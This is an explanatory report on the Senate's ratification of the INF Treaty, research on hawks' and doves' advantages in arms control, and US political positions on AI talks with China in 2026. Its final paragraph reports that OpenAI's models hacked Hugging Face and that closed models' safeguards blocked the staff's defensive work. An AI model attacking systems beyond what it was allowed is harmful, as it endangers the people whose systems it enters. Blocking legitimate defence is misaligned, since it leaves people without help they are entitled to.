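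Biden proposed a simpler solution, a condition in the Senate's resolution of approval. It required the United States to interpret the treaty according to the "common understanding" that the president and the Senate shared when the Senate consented. The evidence for that understanding would be the treaty's text, the resolution and the authoritative statements of officials. A president who wanted a different interpretation would need either an act of Congress or the Senate's consent to a new treaty or protocol. Because the condition bound only the American government, Moscow did not have to agree to it.

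The Foreign Relations Committee adopted the condition by 12 votes to 7, and the White House tried for weeks to weaken it. Byrd refused to compromise, calculating that the treaty would pass with or without it. Senator William Cohen, a Maine Republican, then suggested adding that American law would settle any point without a common understanding. The addition changed little, but it gave Republicans a way to vote for the condition without openly defying Reagan. Dole and other leading Republicans switched to supporting the condition, and on 26 May the Senate adopted it by 72 votes to 27.

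In 1979 Nunn wanted more defence spending in return for his vote on SALT II. Reagan's build-up had already provided that by 1988, so Democrats could instead ask for a condition limiting presidential power. Reagan wrote to the Senate in June, after the treaty had taken effect, to dispute the condition's authority, and Nunn called the letter "entertaining but irrelevant".

### The defeated amendments

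The treaty's opponents knew they could not get the 34 votes needed to defeat it outright, but a simple majority could have passed a "killer" amendment of the kind proposed against SALT II. Other amendments would have delayed the treaty until someone met an unrelated condition. The vote counts below come from Voteview's *100th Congress, Senate, Vote 565* and its records for 20 May, 23 May and 25 May, except the count for Ernest Hollings's amendment, which comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Conservatives Rebuffed in Senate as Bid to Amend INF Treaty Text Fails*.

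| Sponsor | Proposal | Votes against and for |
|---|---|---|
| Helms | Declare the treaty invalid because no Soviet government official had signed it | 91–6 |
| Symms | Wait until the president certified that Moscow was complying with SALT II | 89–8 |
| Helms | Allow withdrawal if either country gave false information | 89–9 |
| Helms | Wait until the president certified the Soviet count of SS-20s | 81–13 |
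| Humphrey | Wait until both countries ratified a treaty cutting strategic arms | 81–5 |
| Humphrey | Wait until NATO had supplies for 15 days of conventional defence | 73–8 |
| Hollings | Exempt cruise missiles with conventional warheads | 69–28 |
| Wallop | Ban missile stages that resembled those of intermediate-range missiles | 68–26 |

The first proposal was based on the fact that Gorbachev led the Communist Party, not the government. Steve Symms of Idaho wanted Moscow to obey a treaty that the Senate had never approved and Reagan had stopped observing in 1986. Senator Larry Pressler, a South Dakota Republican, tried to revive linkage by requiring Reagan to report whether Moscow was keeping the Helsinki agreement, but he also lost. The two amendments that did best dealt with the missiles themselves.

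Reagan was due in Moscow for a summit on 29 May and wanted to exchange the ratification documents there. Some conservative Republicans were willing to let the debate run past that date. Byrd accused them of offering "Mickey Mouse amendments" and hinted that he might hold up the vote if they kept attacking the condition on interpretation. Democrats were largely responsible for getting the treaty approved in time for the summit.

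Supporters had expected about ten senators to vote no on the final day. Only five did: the Republicans Helms, Symms, Wallop and Gordon Humphrey of New Hampshire, and Hollings, a South Carolina Democrat. Howard Baker, whose opposition had hurt SALT II in 1979, was now Reagan's chief of staff and prepared to take the documents to Moscow. The treaty entered into force on 1 June.

### Would a dovish president have won too?

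Several of Reagan's advantages would have helped any president. The Soviet Union would destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States, so nobody could repeat the complaint that SALT I had left the Soviets ahead. Inspectors could check the missile plants that satellites could not see into. The treaty was also narrow and left every American long-range weapon in place. Gorbachev's popularity in the West made an agreement easier to defend, although some conservatives thought it made him more dangerous than his predecessors.

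A Democratic president would have benefited at least as much from the Democratic majority, since its members would not have been rivals reluctant to give him credit. But Democrats alone were at least a dozen votes short of two-thirds. Reagan's record mattered most with the Republicans who supplied the remaining votes. Weinberger, who was known for distrusting Moscow, endorsed the treaty and reminded reporters that he had originally proposed it.

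The votes on amendments give a rough idea of how much support the treaty could have lost and still passed. Hollings's amendment drew 28 votes, the most of any in the table. If all 28 senators had gone on to oppose the treaty, it would still have passed by 70 to 28, four votes more than it needed. A dovish president could therefore have lost many of the senators who backed Reagan and still won. But the senators voted while Reagan was president, and more Republicans might have felt free to oppose the same treaty if a Democrat had signed it. A dovish president still seems to have had a good chance of winning, but by a much smaller margin.

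It is less certain that a dove would have negotiated the same treaty. NATO decided on the American deployment in 1979, while Carter was president, so a Democrat who carried it out would have had the same missiles to trade. But a president more eager for agreement might have accepted something like Haig's "lowest possible number", which would have left some SS-20s in place and made verification harder. Reagan was willing to wait, but waiting worked only because Gorbachev came to power. Goldfien, in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, argues that Gorbachev's dovishness contributed at least as much as Reagan's credibility to ending the Cold War. Gorbachev could give up far more missiles than the United States did because he did not have to defend the exchange to voters or win two-thirds of the votes in a senate.

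## Do hawks have an easier time making agreements with rivals?

The Senate approved Ronald Reagan's INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5 but never voted on Jimmy Carter's SALT II. People often explain contrasts like this with the saying "only Nixon could go to China". Nixon had built his career on opposing communism, so few Americans suspected him of weakness when he visited Beijing in 1972. Political scientists have found good evidence that hawks have an advantage at home. But doves can often win approval too, though they have to give up more to get it, and a hawkish reputation may make it harder to convince a foreign rival.

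### Why a hawk's word counts for more

Voters and most senators lack the president's intelligence reports and expert advice, so they cannot easily judge whether a rival will keep an agreement. They rely instead on what they know about the president. A dove likes agreements and might sign a bad one, but a hawk usually dislikes them, so a hawk's signature suggests that the terms are sound.

Elections may give hawks another reason to compromise. *The Politics of Risking Peace* (Schultz 2005) models two distrustful states that learn over two rounds whether they can cooperate. As Goldfien summarises Schultz's argument, the leader of a hawkish party who pursues diplomacy moves towards the political centre, which may appeal to the median voter, while a dove who does the same moves away from it.

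### A model of the Senate's problem

Kreps and colleagues built a formal model of how a president gets an arms treaty through the Senate. It has three American players. The president negotiates the treaty. The pivotal senator's vote decides whether it reaches two-thirds. The endorser is an expert legislator whom colleagues trust, the role Carter wanted Nunn to play for SALT II. The president and the endorser know whether the rival will keep its side of the deal, but the pivotal senator does not.

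Each player judges an outcome by the same formula:

U = (1 − m) + g·m/(m + f)

Here m is the share of its resources that the United States spends on its military, and f is the same share for the rival. The first part, 1 − m, is what remains for everything else. The fraction m/(m + f) is the American share of the two countries' combined military effort, and it determines how much of the disputed international benefits the United States gets. The number g measures how much a person values those benefits, so hawks have a higher g.

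Suppose both countries spend 0.25 and agree to cut to 0.20. If the rival cheats, it stays at 0.25 while the United States cuts to 0.20. The table compares a dovish president (g = 0.64) with a hawkish one (g = 1.44).

| Outcome | m | f | Value to the dove | Value to the hawk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.070 | 1.470 |
| Both countries cut | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.120 | 1.520 |
| The rival cheats | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.084 | 1.440 |

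Both presidents gain 0.05 from a deal that the rival keeps, because the military balance stays the same and costs less. If the rival cheats, both still save 0.05, but the American share of military effort falls from 0.500 to 0.444. The hawk values that loss at 0.080 and is worse off than with no deal, while the dove values it at only 0.036 and is still better off.

The threshold in this example is g = 0.9. A president with a lower g would sign whether or not the rival was going to cheat, so the pivotal senator learns nothing about safety from the signature. A president with a higher g would sign only if the rival was going to comply. The numbers illustrate the logic but do not meet every condition in the formal proofs, where Kreps and colleagues assume that g is more than four times f.

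A senator who always approved a dovish president's treaties would encourage the president to submit unsafe ones. To prevent this, the senator must sometimes reject treaties that the endorser has not approved, even safe ones. The president therefore has to choose between modest cuts that the endorser will approve and that are certain to pass, and deeper cuts that lack an endorsement and may fail.

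### Endorsers and the price of approval

An endorsement from a defence specialist can solve the dove's problem, but these specialists tend to be more hawkish than their colleagues and may dislike the cuts even when the rival can be trusted. The president can then offer a side payment, which is a concession on another matter in return for the endorsement. Nunn, for example, demanded an increase in defence spending from Carter. These side payments make up the dove's ratification premium.

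An endorsement can reassure people even when the president has given the endorser something in return, because an informed endorser demands more to support a bad deal. Suppose the endorser has the same g as the hawk above, 1.44, and belongs to the opposing party, so he gains 0.08 from denying the president a victory.

- If the deal is safe, he needs 1.470 + 0.080 − 1.520 = 0.030 to support it.
- If the rival will cheat, he needs 1.470 + 0.080 − 1.440 = 0.110.

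Colleagues who see the endorser accept 0.030 can conclude that the deal is safe. A president with a bad deal could offer 0.110, but colleagues could tell from the size of the offer that the deal was bad. Real senators can see a promise of more defence spending, but they cannot calculate so precisely how much the endorser would require, so they would learn less from the promise than the model implies.

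In return for supporting the treaty, the endorser usually gets weapons or military spending that it does not cover. An unrelated favour, such as a bridge in the endorser's state, would look improper and would not show that the country was safe. A dove's treaty may therefore reduce total military effort by much less than its headline cuts would on their own. In the model, a dovish president does best to propose the cuts that someone midway in hawkishness between the president and the endorser would choose.

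Kreps and colleagues found no sign that Moscow objected to the spending that Carter and, later, Barack Obama offered, though a foreign government could argue that the new weapons cancel out the agreement. They conclude that Hubert Humphrey, the Democrat Nixon defeated in 1968, could also have gone to China, "but his ticket would have been more expensive".

### The Senate's record since 1945

The list below comes from Kreps and colleagues and covers the major arms control agreements between Washington and Moscow.

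| Agreement | Signed | President who signed | Senate vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | Kennedy (D) | 80–19 |
| Outer Space Treaty | 1967 | Johnson (D) | 88–0 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1968 | Johnson (D) | 83–15 |
| ABM Treaty | 1972 | Nixon (R) | 88–2 |
| Interim Agreement | 1972 | Nixon (R) | 88–2 |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | 1974 | Nixon (R) | 98–0 |
| Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty | 1976 | Ford (R) | 98–0 |
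| SALT II | 1979 | Carter (D) | No vote |
| INF Treaty | 1987 | Reagan (R) | 93–5 |
| Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty | 1990 | George H. W. Bush (R) | 90–4 |
| START I | 1991 | George H. W. Bush (R) | 93–6 |
| START II | 1993 | George H. W. Bush (R) | 87–4 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | 1996 | Clinton (D) | 48–51 |
| Moscow Treaty | 2002 | George W. Bush (R) | 95–0 |
| New START | 2010 | Obama (D) | 71–26 |

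The Senate approved all nine agreements that Republicans signed, never with more than six votes against. It approved four of the six that Democrats signed, and three of those four had at least fifteen votes against. With so few cases, the difference in approval rates is not statistically significant, but the difference in margins is more striking.

Party is only a rough guide to hawkishness. Ford signed one of the nine Republican agreements in the same year that Reagan attacked him for being soft on Moscow. The results also leave out delays. The Senate took until 1990 to approve the two nuclear test treaties that Nixon and Ford signed.

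### The Moscow Treaty and New START

Kreps and colleagues also compared agreements with similar terms. Their best-matched pair is the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty of 2002, usually called the Moscow Treaty, and New START, which replaced it. Both limited long-range nuclear warheads, and neither required the two countries to destroy warheads they removed from service.

George W. Bush's negotiators completed the Moscow Treaty in five months. It required the United States and Russia each to cut their deployed warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 within ten years. The treaty had no inspection system of its own and relied on the one in START I, which was due to expire first. Senator John Kerry, a Democrat, called it "as flimsy a treaty as the United States Senate has ever considered". His proposal to strengthen verification lost 50 to 45, after his fellow Democrat Joseph Biden joined the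 Republican Richard Lugar in opposing amendments to the resolution of approval. Democrats who wanted a stronger agreement still preferred this one to none, and the Senate approved the treaty unanimously in March 2003.

New START lowered the limit to 1,550 deployed warheads and added a new inspection system. It counted each bomber as a single warhead, no matter how many it could carry, so by some estimates its cuts were shallower than those of the Moscow Treaty. Obama's officials expected it to pass easily, but they needed at least nine Republican votes and soon met resistance.

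Some of the critics' objections reflected the suspicion of doves that the model describes, and concerned the president more than the text. Senator Jeff Sessions, an Alabama Republican, argued that someone who wanted a world without nuclear weapons would not negotiate effectively. Michael McFaul, who worked on Obama's National Security Council staff, recalled that Bush could have told legislators to trust him, but that they "did not trust that Obama had made the best, smartest deal he could".

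Republican senators relied on Jon Kyl of Arizona to judge the treaty. The administration contacted him at least thirty times between August 2009 and November 2010. In May 2010 Obama promised $80 billion to modernise the country's nuclear weapons programme. After Republicans gained seats in the midterm elections that November, he raised the total to about $85 billion over ten years. He also assured the Senate in writing that the treaty would not restrict missile defence.

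Kyl refused to support the treaty anyway. Obama kept the offer in place and turned to Bob Corker, a Tennessee Republican who, like Kyl, was more conservative than the pivotal senator. Secretaries of state from the previous five Republican administrations endorsed the treaty in an article, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs also backed it. On 22 December the Senate approved it by 71 votes to 26.

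The $85 billion reflects more than Obama's reputation. He agreed that the arsenal needed modernising, though he said the offer went beyond what he would have chosen. He also faced problems that Bush had not. Russia had invaded Georgia in 2008, an election was approaching, and the new inspection system gave senators more to examine. But the treaties' terms alone do not easily explain why Obama's, which included inspections, met far more resistance than Bush's, which had none.

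### What voters told researchers

Experiments can isolate the effect of a president's reputation from the other differences between real treaties. Mattes and Weeks (2019) concluded from a series of survey experiments in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* that hawks are in a better position at home than doves to begin reconciling with an enemy.

Mattes and Weeks (2018) ran the main experiment in April and May 2017 with a representative sample of 1,200 Americans. Respondents read about a fictional President Richards facing a tense dispute with China in the Arctic in 2027. The researchers randomly described him as a hawk or a dove, and as a Democrat or a Republican. In half the versions he withdrew troops and cancelled military exercises, and in the rest he left American policy unchanged.

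The withdrawal increased disapproval of a dovish president by 35 percentage points, but of a hawkish one by only 12. Respondents then learned how China had reacted. If China took advantage of the withdrawal, they punished both kinds of president, but doves more severely. If China responded in a friendly way, the hawk gained approval while the dove still lost it. Respondents were more confident that conciliation served the national interest when it came from a hawk, and were more likely to see a conciliatory hawk as a moderate.

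These results support the saying about Nixon, but they also show that peace gestures can hurt hawks politically. The only president who gained from making one was a hawk whose gesture succeeded.

Goldfien cites Cold War polling that fits the experiment's results. Approval of Carter's Soviet policy fell as he sought cooperation, while approval of Reagan's rose when he began dealing with Moscow more actively. But Carter was dealing with Brezhnev, and Reagan's approval improved when he was dealing with Gorbachev, so the polls cannot show how much of the difference was due to the presidents' reputations.

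### Who would a rival rather deal with?

A hawk may have more trouble finding a willing partner abroad, because a foreign government can reasonably wonder whether a conciliatory hawk is setting a trap. According to Good Authority's *Trump wants a deal with the Taliban* (2020), Mattes and Weeks surveyed another 1,455 people in the United States in November 2019. Respondents were more opposed to reconciliation when the foreign leader was a hawk, because they doubted that the other country would keep its promises.

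In 2021 the two researchers tested this in more detail. They told Americans that a Russian leader had closed military bases in the Arctic and asked whether the United States should close some too. In one version, with 2,186 respondents, the United States started out stronger in the region. When Russia closed one of its seven bases, about 30 per cent of respondents wanted the United States to close bases too if the Russian leader was a hawk. Support was 16 percentage points higher if the leader was a dove.

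In the other version, with 2,389 respondents, Russia began as the stronger power and remained so after closing one of its nine bases. Only 17 per cent wanted to respond in kind when the Russian leader was a hawk, and the share was less than 3 points higher when he was a dove. The dove's advantage was clearer, at 6 points, when Russia closed seven bases and so lost its lead. A foreign leader's reputation therefore mattered most when respondents felt secure enough to take a risk.

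Foreign governments may also make concessions to keep a dove in office. The political scientist Joe Clare argues in *Hawks, Doves, and International Cooperation* that a dove with hawkish domestic opposition has more bargaining power abroad, because a rival that refuses to make concessions may soon face a less accommodating successor. By this argument, the other country could make some of the concessions needed to satisfy American hawks. Kreps and colleagues accept that this can happen, but point out that an endorser can always ask the president for more after the signing.

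Goldfien combines the domestic and foreign arguments by asking whether voters can remove the leader. In a democracy, a leader must convince the public that an agreement is wise, so a hawk's credibility helps. In an autocracy, the public has little say, so a dove's greater desire for agreement matters more. Goldfien therefore expects rivalries to end most easily when a hawk leads the democracy and a dove leads the autocracy.

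Some autocrats answer to senior officials who can remove them, but Goldfien argues that this does not restore the hawk's advantage. Such officials usually know enough about foreign affairs to judge an agreement themselves, so they rely less on the leader's reputation.

The theory also covers how leaders choose their partners. Mao Zedong told Nixon that he preferred rightists because they could do what people on the left only talked about. Gorbachev later wrote that Reagan's most important quality was that he "had the trust of the American people". Reagan was drawn to Gorbachev's interest in cooperation, and Goldfien found no evidence that Reagan worried that Soviet public opinion would block an agreement.

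Goldfien's other case is the peace between Egypt and Israel. Menachem Begin, the Israeli prime minister elected in 1977, was a hard-liner, which helped him persuade Israelis to give up the Sinai Peninsula. Just before the Israeli parliament voted on the Camp David accords of 1978, 75 per cent of Israelis supported them. Anwar Sadat, Egypt's president, did not depend on voters, so he could take larger risks. He flew to Jerusalem in 1977 to address Israel's parliament and kept negotiating after several of his foreign ministers resigned.

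The two cases differ in geography, the balance of power and whether the rivals were fighting over territory, so any one of these factors is less likely to explain both agreements. But because both cases paired a democratic hawk with an autocratic dove and both succeeded, they cannot show that other pairings do worse. Goldfien recommends testing the theory on the full range of international rivalries. Autocratic doves face dangers other than elections. Islamist soldiers assassinated Sadat in 1981, and Soviet hard-liners tried to overthrow Gorbachev in 1991, although neither group was motivated only by foreign policy.

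If Goldfien is right, a hawk in Washington isn't enough to reach an agreement with Russia or China, and the emergence of a dovish leader in Moscow or Beijing could matter just as much.

### When the advantage may not hold

In the model, a senator who, out of party loyalty, wants to deny the president a victory behaves exactly like a more hawkish senator without that motive. Senate votes alone therefore cannot show how many of New START's opponents distrusted Obama's judgement and how many wanted him to fail.

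Polarisation means presidents must concede more to win approval in either case. In 1963, 76 per cent of the Republican senators who voted supported Kennedy's test ban. Only 7 per cent supported Clinton's in 1999, and about a third supported New START. Kreps and colleagues expect Democratic presidents to face larger demands, sometimes refuse them, and rely more on executive agreements, which avoid the two-thirds Senate vote.

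The surveys have a different weakness. Respondents read a short description that stated whether the president was a hawk. Real voters may disagree about that, and most pay little attention to arms control. Just before the vote on New START, 83 per cent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they had heard little or nothing about it. The surveys are therefore better evidence about a dramatic public gesture, such as Nixon's trip to China, than about a technical treaty.

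Historical comparisons may also understate the risks for doves, because doves can choose when to act. Goldfien cites research suggesting that dovish leaders may pursue diplomacy with rivals when they are comfortably ahead in the polls. If so, the historical record would leave out many overtures that doves judged too dangerous to attempt.

Hawks may not attempt an agreement at all. In the model, a sufficiently hawkish president signs nothing, because even the smallest cuts the rival would accept are too large for the president. Mattes and Weeks assigned their fictional hawks to make peace, so their results show how Americans react when a hawk seeks peace, but not how often hawks do so. Reagan did not sign an arms treaty with Moscow until his seventh year in office.

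## Who in American politics supports AI talks with China, and who opposes them?

American politicians disagree less about AI talks with China than their quarrels over President Donald Trump's summits suggest. AI talks are official US–China discussions of the risks, limits and military uses of advanced AI. In September 2026 many Democrats urged Trump to negotiate an agreement. One Republican committee chairman thought Chinese leader Xi Jinping should not have been in Washington, but still hoped he and Trump would make progress on AI. Politicians argued more fiercely about what Trump might give China in return and whether he would bargain well.

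### What the two governments have agreed

The first official talks took place in Geneva in 2024, under President Joe Biden, and achieved little. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign policy institute, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy specialists who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. Later that year, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, would always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The one-sentence agreement took a year of "grinding diplomacy", according to CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026).

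Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the administration's name for the secretary of defense), said afterwards that the two countries would keep discussing whether to set AI guardrails together (Mitchell 2026, *Hegseth*). In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). China's commerce ministry called the talks the countries' first AI dialogue, although officials had met in Geneva two years earlier.

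Later that week Trump hosted Xi in Washington for a state visit. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and the two leaders agreed to use it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The governments also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups might keep disputes from escalating.

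Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent gave more detail the next day, but he was inconsistent. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes. In the same interview he said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. Unlike the first rule, which would cover the choice of each target, the second would let AI carry out smaller strikes alone.

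Neither government has published terms that would settle the difference. Neither has explained how the understanding will work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The talks may also suffer from a shortage of suitable officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government has an institution that can test AI models, has authority over national security, and understands industrial policy. Much of the American work has fallen to Bessent, whose department deals mainly with finance.

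### Democrats who want an agreement

On 23 September, the day Xi arrived in Washington, 17 Democratic senators wrote to Trump to support the dialogue and ask him to personally raise AI with Xi. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland led the effort, and the others included Maria Cantwell of Washington State, Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts and Tammy Duckworth of Illinois. In *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, a release from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats, Cantwell's office described the goal as a formal agreement on developing, testing and using the most advanced models. The senators also wanted humans to keep control of autonomous systems, and they wanted "technological verification" of whatever the two governments agreed.

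According to *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS, the senators went further in their letter and asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in developing advanced AI. They pointed to nuclear arms talks with the Soviet Union as proof that rivals could agree on limits and check that they were kept. They considered existing safeguards in both countries too weak, because testing before release was voluntary in the United States and they did not know how consistently China applied its own rules. But they did not want Congress to wait for China before strengthening the rules at home.

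The summit produced much less than this. A dialogue and an incident channel don't commit either country to any standard or limit, so there is nothing yet to verify. Only about a third of the Senate's Democrats signed the letter, so it is better evidence of interest in an agreement than of a settled party position.

House Democrats had written a more modest letter five days earlier, to Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. Gregory Meeks of New York, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, led it with Ami Bera and Sara Jacobs of California, and 26 colleagues joined them. House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026) lists four aims:

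- shared standards and "red lines" for AI safety
- a permanent channel for AI emergencies and for reporting anomalous events
- measures to deal with the spread of advanced AI to third parties
- contact between American and Chinese researchers on AI safety.

Bessent proposed an incident channel within days, although he may have planned it already. The House Democrats, who didn't ask for a pause, argued that both countries were vulnerable to the same dangers, such as an AI-designed pathogen or a cyberattack on infrastructure, and had no reliable way to warn each other.

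James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, made a similar argument after the November elections. He said the Chinese Communist Party did not want rogue AI agents hacking its water authorities any more than Americans did (Robles and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress*). A politician can make this argument without vouching for China's good faith, because it relies on China's fear for its own systems.

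### Democrats who distrust Trump's bargaining

Warren signed the senators' letter and, on the same day, joined the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, at a news conference attacking Trump's dealings with China over export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Schumer said Trump had "negotiated away our export controls" and was giving China what it needed to win the AI race, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

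Warren wanted Trump to negotiate rules for AI but did not want him to trade away chips in the process. She wanted Congress to set chip policy by law, and said that Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, should be "nowhere near the negotiating table".

A White House spokesman, Kush Desai, replied that "these same Democrats" had stood by while the Biden administration let critical technologies go abroad. Biden had allowed Nvidia to sell certain chips in China, so some of the Democrats' anger was probably partisan. But Trump had also loosened the controls in some cases, such as by licensing sales of an older Nvidia processor, the H200, in May. Few Chinese companies bought it. Nvidia reported that H200 sales in China made up less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue in the second quarter.

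Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee, accused Trump of "giving away the store to China". His examples in IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* (2026) were broken Chinese promises to buy American farm goods and restrictions on rare-earth minerals. Wyden was attacking a trade bargain and the president who made it, so his remarks are weak evidence of his views on AI talks.

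### Republicans on the summit

Republican senators were less united behind Trump than the Democrats' attacks might suggest. The statements below come from that IANS report and from IANS's *Republican senator rejects China ‘sellout’ charge* (2026), KSL's *What Republicans want — and don't want — to see* (2026) and ABC News' *Trump is giving China's Xi a warm welcome* (2026).

| Senator | View of the September summit | Main concern |
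|---|---|---|
| Steve Daines, Montana | Praised both leaders for "working in a constructive manner" | Keeping the American lead in AI |
| John Barrasso, Wyoming, majority whip | Said Trump was negotiating from strength | Chinese theft of American technology |
| John Curtis, Utah | "Cautiously, I'm supportive" | Poor preparation and decisions made "off the cuff"; Taiwan |
| Roger Wicker, Mississippi, chairman of the Armed Services Committee | Would not have invited Xi, but hoped for progress on trade and AI | Taiwan; Chinese harassment of Filipino sailors |

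When Schumer suggested that Trump would sell out American interests, Barrasso replied that Trump's policy was "peace through strength", the phrase Ford adopted in 1976 when he stopped saying "détente". Daines gave the fullest defence of the summit. He called the US-China relationship "too big to fail" and argued that the world's two largest economies and military powers had to deal with each other. He also warned that China was ahead in putting AI to use, although American models were more capable.

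Wicker came closest to opposing the meeting. He mocked the state dinner course by course and called Xi "a brutal, unelected, and oppressive dictator". But he objected mainly to the honour the visit gave Xi. He wanted Trump to use the meeting to raise American complaints, and did not ask him to leave AI off the agenda.

Other Republicans feared that Trump would make concessions on Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims, in return for good relations with Beijing. Schumer had a similar fear about chips. After the May summit, Washington had paused a $14 billion arms sale to Taiwan, and Trump had called such sales a "very good negotiating chip". Mitch McConnell of Kentucky and three Republican colleagues wrote to Rubio urging him to proceed with aid and arms sales. John Kennedy of Louisiana wanted Trump to answer "hell no" if Xi asked him to abandon Taiwan.

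### The China hawks in Congress

Tom Cotton of Arkansas and Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, both Republicans, have focused on chips. Cotton's bill would require devices that track the location of advanced chips, and exporters would have to report any that were diverted. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar bill in March by 42 votes to 0. Ricketts's bill aims to get allied countries to stop selling chipmaking equipment to manufacturers in hostile states, and Schumer is a cosponsor. Neither bill would prevent American officials from discussing AI risks with China. As Warren's position shows, a senator could vote for both and still support the dialogue, so sponsoring them is poor evidence of opposition to talks.

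The House Select Committee on China, set up in 2023, is the main institutional base for hawks in Congress. Before Xi's September visit, it released a video calling him "the biggest opponent of freedom and liberty in the world". On 20 November, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, it published a joint investigation, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

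John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, nevertheless supported presidential meetings. In the committee's *Moolenaar Joined Face the Nation to Discuss Nvidia and Jensen Huang* (2026), he called them important because everyone had an interest in reducing nuclear risk. He was not talking about AI, but it would be odd to accept talks about nuclear catastrophe and refuse them about AI catastrophe. He expected no agreements, saying that China had resisted joining any. He wanted Congress to write the chip controls into law so that they would survive a change of president.

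Outside Congress, the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, has gone further than Moolenaar. Its *AI Dialogue with China*, subtitled "Talk, But Don't Sign Anything", cites the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 as one of its examples. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history, while countries that kept the treaty limited their own. The example is a serious warning, but the convention had no inspection system, unlike the INF Treaty. The example is therefore a stronger argument against agreements that nobody can check than against signing any agreement.

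Carnegie supports official talks but would reject any deal that eased chip controls in return for Chinese promises on AI safety. Steven Kelly and Mark Beall are more hopeful in *Ahead of Beijing*. Kelly worked on cybersecurity at the National Security Council, and Beall directed AI strategy at a Pentagon centre. Both have since travelled to Shanghai and Beijing to look for common ground on loss of control, meaning AI systems that escape human direction. Their careers make it harder to dismiss interest in such talks as naivety about China.

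### Inside the administration

Trump has been the most prominent American critic of guardrails, but he has also approved talks about them. On 22 September he told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, hours before meeting Xi, he posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Xi then stood beside him and said AI must always remain under human control. The White House announced the new dialogue the next day, and by November Trump was talking about joint guardrails.

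Roytburg concludes that the administration's public posture and private diplomacy do not fully match. Trump may object to international regulation of American companies but accept a direct line to Beijing for emergencies, which would explain the difference. That position would allow an incident channel and a promise about military decisions, but probably not the shared standards the senators requested.

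Bessent and Hegseth have both defended talks while insisting that the United States stay ahead. Bessent said the Shenzhen understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview described the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Hegseth spoke of a "competing tension" between setting guardrails and keeping an advantage.

Officials have disagreed most clearly over chip restrictions. Bessent had said publicly that his department and Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department saw them differently, though he played this down in November. Moolenaar, whose committee was then investigating allegations of Chinese spying connected with Nvidia, asked why Commerce had "so adamantly opposed" export controls. On 16 November, Commerce tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres, but Trump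 and Xi still met in Shenzhen three days later.

### What the AI companies want

The leaders of two of the biggest American AI companies have asked for international rules. On 23 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI addressed the UN Security Council. Amodei proposed starting with something every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then develop ways to check each other's commitments and, finally, a global alert system. Altman asked for rapid, shared reporting of incidents.

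Both had also announced that month that they were slowing their own AI development. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes Altman as writing that no amount of American competition "should justify recklessness". Amodei was more concerned about foreign competition, and warned that Chinese companies would create a "significant national security risk" if they eventually pulled ahead. An agreement with China would reduce that risk, so Anthropic has reason to support talks even if it thinks a slowdown is right either way.

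The companies also have commercial interests. Roytburg points out that a few rich companies could most easily afford extensive testing and verification. Clément Delangue, who runs the AI company Hugging Face, told the Security Council that the greater risk was control of AI by a handful of companies and countries. OpenAI's models had hacked his company that summer. When his staff tried to defend it with closed American models, the safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not join Amodei and Altman's appeal either, and expressed doubts about it in a television interview.

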